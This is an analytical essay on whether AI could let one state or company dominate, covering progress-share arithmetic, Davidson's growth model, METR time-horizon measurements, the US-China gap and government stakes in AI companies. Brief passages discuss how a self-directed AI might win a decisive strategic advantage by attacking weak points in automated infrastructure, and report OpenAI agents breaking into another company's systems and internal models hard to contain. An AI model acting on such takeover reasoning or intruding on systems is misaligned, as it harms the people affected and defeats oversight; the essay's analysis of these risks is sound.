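#### How large a share of progress the leader would need

Kokotajlo still thinks a single company could become able to dominate if it made about 30 percent of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. For a rough check on that figure, suppose the leader produces a share *h* of all new ideas and keeps them secret, while everyone else publishes everything. After the total number of ideas has doubled several times, followers know a share of about 1 − *h*, so the leader knows about 1/(1 − *h*) times as many ideas as they do.

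| Share of progress the leader makes and hides | Leader's ideas compared with a follower's | Lead in time if ideas double every year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 8 weeks |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 year |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.3 years |

World output has recently doubled about every 25 years, so a 30-year lead is a little more than one doubling. If a conqueror needs that much of an advantage, the leader would have to make and hide more than half of all progress, so 30 percent looks too low. Thirty percent might be enough if the secrets were concentrated in a few weapons. But the leader would still have to hide nearly all of its discoveries, because a company that makes 30 percent of progress and publishes two thirds of it hides only 10 percent.

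Kokotajlo also thinks dominance is probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because spying and changing jobs would still happen at a human pace. Stolen software also takes time to understand. If the leader is four months ahead and a follower needs four months to understand the leader's code, the follower gains little by stealing it. AI could help the follower understand the code faster, but it could also help the leader catch spies.

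### Why a state might manage what a company couldn't

People who doubt that anyone could dominate after a slow takeoff often cite Christiano, who did object to Kokotajlo's argument. He pointed out that a company can't get far on its own ideas because it also needs chips, energy and other firms' inventions, and rivals that sell their technology have more money to buy these things. If the rest of the economy doubled every year and a company's budget stayed fixed, its spending power relative to the rest of the economy would fall to an eighth of its original level after three years.

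Kokotajlo replied that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy and spending the money on a secret project. The project's budget would then grow with the economy even if the project never sold anything. Christiano agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He added that this would tend to take less time as growth accelerated.

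This concession is a serious problem for the AI-state view, because Christiano's objection is mainly a reason to doubt that a company could pull ahead. A state that acquired its country's best AI company could give it tax money and order it to stop publishing, which would put the state in a much better position to pull ahead than the company had been.

States also start out much larger than companies. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a company that spends $1 billion a year would have to double about 17 times to match it. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would have to double twice. Kokotajlo doesn't think small size rules out conquest, citing Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and controlled the Aztec capital two years later. But Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders.

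Several weaker countries could join forces against a leader. Kokotajlo expects this to be harder in AI than in trade, because he thinks research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. A large coalition would also have more people who might leak its secrets. Christiano thinks AI progress depends mostly on computing power, energy, data and other software. If he is right, countries could catch up by pooling their chips, and secrecy would help the leader less. But the richest state could then pull ahead without secrets by buying more chips than everyone else combined.

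### Dominance through a single weapon

A state might not need a broad lead if, as Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, a small edge in one kind of attack can be decisive. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so defenders have to stop every attack. Ordinary economic growth has often given attackers a temporary edge of this kind.

Sotala is writing about an AI that acts for itself. Such an AI would have to be able to rebuild after an attack, since it would gain nothing by killing the people who ran its power stations if it couldn't run them itself. It would also need weapons that hit its enemies without damaging what it depends on. Both requirements are stricter for a state. Governments generally avoid engineered pandemics because these could spread to their own people, and a conqueror that bought its chips abroad would need the foreign factories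 intact.

The size of the lead an attacker needs also depends on its values. In Sotala's example, an AI whose goal was for living humans to be happy would need subtler methods, and probably greater abilities, than one whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi. By the same reasoning, a government unwilling to kill millions of foreigners would need a larger lead than one willing to do so.

These limits could weaken during a slow takeoff. Vadim Kosoy notes in a comment on *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that as people automate more infrastructure, an AI could more easily survive without them and would find more weak points to attack. The years of gradual adoption that AI-states need would therefore also make a single successful attack more likely to be decisive.

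### Outgrowing the rest of the world

One country might become dominant without conquering others. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could grow to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output.

Economies have tended to grow exponentially. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the larger one stays the same number of times as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then use its output to build more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. In his model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size:

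*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the country's starting output, *t* is the time elapsed, and *k* is the same constant for every country. Suppose *k* is 0.01 a year and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, so the first initially grows by 2 percent a year and the second by 1 percent. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, and the first is six times as large. After 49 years they are 100 and just under 2, and the first is 51 times as large.

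The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so growth would have to stop following it before then. Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would reach that speed, because output would go from doubling in four years to doubling in one. But Forethought's essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth that much.

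#### Trade

Countries that trade with one another can grow as a single bloc. If the United States produced 25 percent of the world's output and stopped trading, the countries producing the other 75 percent could outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull ahead this way.

Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of the world's output. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25 percent to about 73 percent. The comparison is loose, because Britain's share started so small that even at its peak it was only about a tenth. The United States and its allies wouldn't need such a rise, since together they already produce more than half.

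But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. Davidson suggests that a break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave every country's share unchanged. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months.

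But the losses might not be equal. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the others lose one third of theirs. The leader's share falls to about 43 percent, and the others can outgrow it. Davidson thinks a gradual break is more plausible, but a gradual break would also give the other countries time to find new suppliers.

#### Copying

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to one state pulling ahead to be that other states could copy its technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had developed. He expects the leader in AI to struggle to prevent this, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries.

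He gives the example of an American AI that shows German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several American companies compete to sell this advice, German firms might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there. To stop this, the American government would have to ban its companies from these very profitable sales, and Chinese companies might sell the advice instead.

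A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objected that people might be unable to copy machines designed by a superintelligence, or might succeed only after the machines were obsolete. Davidson answered that other countries would have powerful AI too. The commenter then argued that a leader with a six-month head start would use it to stop other countries from getting that AI. They therefore disagree mainly about sabotage and politics, which Davidson's growth model leaves out.

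A winning bloc might also break up. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would face less risk of a split because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such a bloc could still contain several states with their own laws and armies, so its victory wouldn't necessarily leave a single great power.

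Pulling ahead would be harder for a company than for a state. In one of Davidson's calculations, a company starts with $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after general AI arrives, it would need more than eight years. He later decided that he had started the nine months too early and that a company had a better chance, though he still thinks it would probably fail.

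#### Whether economic size would bring control

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* leaves out military questions. In the discussion of the essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made much the same objection as Fearon. He pointed out that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but nuclear weapons keep the United States from dominating either. Davidson conceded that he should have addressed this, but replied that such a large economic advantage would eventually bring technology that could disable those weapons.

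Until that happened, Russia could become an AI-state in a world where another country produced nearly everything.

Expanding into space could make such a position permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. A leader's advantage would normally shrink once it ran out of new technology to discover and the others caught up. But if a country had 90 percent of the world's output when it expanded into space, it might claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources and keep them.

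### What decides the number of powers in scenario studies

Two recent studies each describe eight possible futures, and neither uses takeoff speed as a main dimension. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sorts its futures by how centralised general AI development is and by who gains power from it. The researchers revised their scenarios after interviewing 26 experts, who often named centralisation as an important influence on the outcome.

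The cost of building general AI strongly affects how many powers each scenario ends up with. In "The Wild Frontier", general AI is cheap to build, so many states, companies and other groups have it, and both the United States and its adversaries lose power. In "Cold War 2", chips and data centres are so expensive that only the United States and China can lead. "The New '90s" has one leading power because the American government directs AI development and protects it from theft, while other countries fall more than a year behind.

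Another of their scenarios shows that having many AI developers doesn't necessarily lead to many powers. Companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build general AI, but the United States pulls ahead because it adopts AI quickly and works with its allies to keep chips from its rivals. Pavel and colleagues chose their eight scenarios for potential impact rather than likelihood, so the scenarios can't be assumed to be equally likely. They also chose the outcomes in advance, so the scenarios can't test whether centralisation causes those outcomes.

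Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, ask three questions in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Will AI reach superintelligence or level off for a long time? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to build the best AI, or mainly using what already exists? If superintelligence is possible, the other two answers give four worlds:

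| | China races | China doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is hard | The United States and China compete for a lasting lead | The United States leads alone |
| Copying is easy | Superintelligence spreads widely | The United States leads alone, but only briefly |

Sullivan and Feldman thus treat ease of copying separately from how far AI advances. That fits Kokotajlo's correction and Davidson's main doubt, both of which depend on how much followers can learn from the leader. A slow takeoff could leave only one great power if secrecy were tight, and a fast one could leave several if everyone quickly obtained the same models.

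Their third question is less independent than it appears in the table. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence, so American success could end the conditions that let the United States lead alone. American policy, particularly export controls, also affects how easy copying is. Their framework includes no rival except China, so it is of little use for judging whether India or France could become a great power.

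Kokotajlo thinks a leading project that kept its AI under control might choose not to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. Rivals could also demand a share of the technology if they discovered the project in time.

Governments can be slow to act on such a discovery. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed an enormous secret biological weapons programme. But British and American inspectors didn't visit its laboratories until January 1991. This 15-month delay was about four times the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive.

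## How fast AI is advancing and how far apart countries are

A lead of a few months is worth more when AI is improving quickly. As of late 2026, measurements of how fast AI is improving are fairly good for programming and mathematics but much weaker for most other work. Estimates of the gap between the United States and China are even rougher.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, devised the time horizon, the best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI model six tries at each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50 percent time horizon is the task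 length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work. METR also times people who are new to each task, so an experienced employee may finish the same work in much less than two hours.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

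The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran an earlier METR analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would change a 27-hour horizon to 12 or 62 hours. Long tasks are the hardest to time. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

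The same proportional increase in a time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

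Models also do worse when a computer can't check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Much of a ministry's work is hard to check, so AI could improve far more slowly at governing than at coding.

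### AI agents doing AI research

AI companies have begun to publish how well AI does on their own research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

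An earlier OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found in September that agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. But people still chose what to research, and they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these figures contradict METR's. He compares the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. When he compares the same models, the difference shrinks to a factor of 33. He also finds that the task length estimated from OpenAI's data grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

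Part of this difference probably comes from the tasks. METR's are clearly specified and possible, while employees may give an agent something vague or impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80 percent of the time, and a real agent, which also fails some possible tasks, would have no 80 percent horizon. But impossible tasks would explain the slow growth only if employees also gave agents harder work as the agents improved.

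A small METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, but it measured what people and AI achieve together, which is closer to how research is done now.

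### Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI research might be able to keep speeding itself up through better algorithms alone, without more chips. The best evidence that something like this has started comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Progress on that scale has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that progress roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

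METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The figure also depends on how the index spaces its scores. If ten points near the top of the scale are easier to gain than ten points lower down, scores could rise faster without research speeding up.

Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Her argument has three steps:

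1. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half. If the contribution from computing power stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times.
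3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the increase has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic employees informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. That agrees with Cotra's figure, but people judge their own productivity poorly. Cotra's second step also uses a simple formula that may not hold for increases this large.

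Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Suppose a doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and makes research twice as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, it will arrive in nine months, and the one after that in less than seven. If the next doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work, it will arrive in 15 months, and progress will slow.

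Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But METR was not testing research with a fixed supply of chips, and nobody has yet shown that AI research can keep accelerating without more computing power. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as AI removes other obstacles, and says its own supply has grown significantly since 2025. Agents also use a lot of computing power. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October.

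METR's assessment nevertheless changed some forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project had thought the real world was behind the scenario. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

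This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. OpenAI slowed down briefly in 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and in August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Astra's share of the chips then fell by 59 percent in a week, but work on other models absorbed about 85 percent of the lost share. A pause that covers only the most dangerous model may slow research less than it seems to.

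### What a soft or hard takeoff would look like

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will take about 22 months to grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a year of human work. If each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, they will get there in about 13 months. If each takes half as long as the one before, they will get there in seven months, and further doublings will follow within days.

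In a soft takeoff, the doubling time would stay roughly constant or shrink gradually for years. In a hard takeoff, it would shrink so quickly that models would go from completing month-long projects to completing tasks too long for METR to measure before METR could finish preparing new ones. The doubling time has halved since early 2025, which is a step toward a hard takeoff, though part of the drop may be due to METR changing its tasks.

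Research speed also helps distinguish a soft takeoff from a hard one. Anthropic's research now moves about twice as fast as it used to. At that pace, four years of ordinary progress would take two years, which is a soft takeoff. At the 25-fold pace that *AI 2027* describes, it would take about two months, which is a hard takeoff. By OpenAI's measure, a takeoff would be hard if, within a few months, agents went from completing half of short research tasks to running whole projects without help.

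These measurements currently fit a soft takeoff that is speeding up. The economy is even further from a hard takeoff, because the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano describes has not begun.

### How far China trails the United States

Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level on Epoch's capabilities index. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. The AI Futures Project's estimates of 4 and 7 months fall within that range.

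The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared American and Chinese models directly in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). The best American model it tested solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. But converting that difference into a lead in months requires knowing how fast scores were rising, and both countries have released much better models since.

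Seven months is therefore a reasonable but uncertain estimate of the public gap. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a seven-month lag makes the leader about 3.9 times as capable, by the formula 2^(*L*/*d*). If the best American models have a horizon of 27 hours, the best Chinese ones would have a horizon of about seven hours. The ratio would be 2.2 with a four-month lag and 15 with a 14-month lag. When horizons doubled every seven months, a seven-month lag meant a ratio of only 2.

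This calculation combines a lag on Epoch AI's index with a doubling time from METR's tasks, and a country may not trail by the same number of months on both. The result is also a ratio of task lengths, which doesn't translate directly into a ratio of national power. A horizon 3.9 times as long (27 hours instead of seven) might make no difference to a tax office whose tasks all take less than an hour, but it might be decisive in a cyberattack that a model with a seven-hour horizon can't complete.

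Time horizons also don't measure how much work a country's AI can do. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A country with weaker models could solve them all as quickly as one with stronger models if it had enough chips to run many copies at once.

### The gap in computing power

China has far fewer chips, however. Segal's figures show a fivefold lead for the United States, but they are 18 months old, and such counts can miss clusters that their owners keep secret.

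Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If China's total capacity also doubled every nine months, it would take about 21 months to reach the current US level, which is three times China's estimated lag in capability. The difference suggests that Chinese developers use limited computing power well, learn a great deal from American work, or both. Segal says China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented.

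The shortage of chips would hurt China more if AI took over much of the work of research, government or war, because the number of AI copies a country could run would then limit how much work it got done. Capacity to run AI agents is growing especially fast, which Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) attributes largely to newer chips. American export controls make those chips harder for China to buy.

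### American companies that use Chinese models

Many businesses are content with models that trail the best by several months. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

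The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. China couldn't withdraw models these companies had already downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones. A model might also contain hidden flaws that its users don't find.

Wide use of Chinese models doesn't show that China is catching up. An American company can use a Chinese model for cheap routine work and an American one for the hardest problems. Publishing Chinese models may even help the United States keep its lead, since American researchers can study them while American companies keep their own best models secret. Kokotajlo thought a secretive leader would have this advantage.

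Open-weight models also limit how far other countries can fall behind. If France or India can download the best Chinese model and has the chips to run it, it need not trail the United States by much more than China does. That would change if Chinese companies followed American ones and stopped publishing their models' weights.

### Models that only their developers can use

The true gap may be larger than seven months, because the comparison covers only models that companies have released. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic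 said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Suppose the best internal American models are four months ahead of the public ones, and Chinese companies release their models as soon as they are ready. The real American lead would then be 11 months, and the ratio of time horizons would rise from 3.9 to 8.3. If Chinese companies also have internal models two months ahead of their public ones, the lead would be nine months and the ratio 5.7. These figures are only illustrations, because neither country publishes how far ahead its internal models are.

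Holding models back could also widen the lead over time. Rivals can train their own models on a public model's answers, but they can't do this with a model they have no access to. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If American companies keep their best models and methods secret, Chinese developers will have to discover more for themselves or steal it.

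The secrecy also applies to the American government. An internal model can speed up its developer's research from the first day, but government agencies, courts and the military can't use it until the company gives them access. The United States could therefore have the most capable AI in the world while its government used a model several months older.

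## How states buy into, direct or take over AI companies

A government whose best AI comes from private companies can buy their services, regulate them, buy their shares or take them over. Turchin and colleagues expected states to acquire the companies. So far the American government has gained more control over AI companies by deciding what they may sell, and on what terms, than by owning any part of them.

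| Instrument | Income | Votes | Veto | Access to models | Command over their use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Yes | Few | Only with a special share | No | No |
| Purchase contract | No | No | No | Yes | Only for the state's own use, within agreed terms |
| Security rules and licensing | No | No | Over releases | For testing | Can forbid uses but not order them |
| Emergency powers | No | No | Sometimes | Ahead of other customers | Temporary, and open to challenge in court |
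| Full nationalisation | Yes | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table runs from the least state control to the most. A minority stake comes first even though it makes the state a part-owner. A government with 5 percent of a company receives 5 percent of any dividends, but the other shareholders can outvote it on everything, whereas a regulator that owns no shares can keep the company's main product off the market.

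Since 2024, some researchers have used the term soft nationalisation for state control of a company through contracts, rules and security requirements, without ownership. A government might first ask for reports on large training runs, then require security clearances for senior researchers, and eventually decide which models the company may train. Ordinary regulation also limits companies, but an airline that needs permission to fly a new type of aircraft has not been nationalised. The term fits better once officials make decisions that owners normally make, such as which customers get scarce computing power.

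### Government shares in AI companies

For decades the American government largely avoided owning shares in private companies except in emergencies, as Duprey (2026) notes in *Is President Trump About to Buy a Stake in OpenAI?* In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to the company. It would profit if the shares rose, but it took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained almost no say in how Intel operates.

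Two months earlier, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the American government had gained much more power from a single share that cost it nothing. This "golden share" lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials reportedly threatened a veto. A golden share in an AI company could let a government veto a foreign takeover or the publication of a model's weights.

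The government has since used grants to get more shares. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing in exchange for shares. The stake in GlobalFoundries was reportedly 1 percent (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

In early June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the US government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump said on 5 June that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which could pay dividends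 to American households.

In July, Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) reported that the donation could be 5 percent of the company. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 percent as well. If only OpenAI gave shares, officials would have a financial reason to favour it over its rivals. Wang's *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (2026) describes the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure over the risks of AI and who should share in its profits.

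Anthropic was staying out of these talks in June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In early July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

#### What the shares would cost

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. Both valuations are months old, and Anthropic's is probably far too low now, so the table also shows a company worth $1 trillion.

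| | Valuation | 5 percent | 51 percent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI (March 2026) | $852 billion | $43 billion | $435 billion |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | $380 billion | $19 billion | $194 billion |
| A company worth $1 trillion | $1,000 billion | $50 billion | $510 billion |

Buying 51 percent of OpenAI at that price would cost nearly half as much as the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. The actual cost would probably be higher, because other shareholders would raise their price once they knew the government wanted a majority.

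A government that bought an AI company's shares might still not control it. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of Anthropic's. To run either company, a government would also have to change these arrangements.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI, divided among roughly 130 million American households, would come to about $330 each. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value every year, each household would get about $16 annually. OpenAI would have to become many times more valuable for the payments to replace much lost income.

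Whoever wins the next presidential election would inherit any shares the government still held. Looking ahead to 2028, progressives are already considering how to use these stakes for their own goals, according to Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics of the administration's interventions include the libertarian Republican senator Rand Paul and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Both parties therefore include politicians who want the government to own shares in companies and others who object to its market interventions.

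### Contracts and the dispute over Claude

A contract gives the government access to AI only on terms the company accepts. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

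Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute as the court described it. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

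Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation. She found that Claude was no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

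The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. But Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers.

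Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

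The Pentagon failed to make Anthropic change its terms, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which is at least ten times the value of the contract. Other AI companies now know what a similar refusal might cost them.

The government has still relied on Anthropic, however. Reports in early June suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Anthropic had also placed engineers inside the agency.

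### Permission to release a model

According to the Cairo Review, soft nationalisation is already under way in the United States and is likely to proceed in stages, with officials first finding out what the companies are building, then gaining a say over releases, and later tying the companies into military and intelligence work. In practice, the stages have not strictly followed this order, since Anthropic's engineers were working inside the NSA before Congress had given anyone the power to block a model.

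An executive order that Trump issued in June 2026 lets companies voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a new model before its release. If AI capability keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a company's best internal model after a 30-day wait could be about 20 percent more capable than the one it releases.

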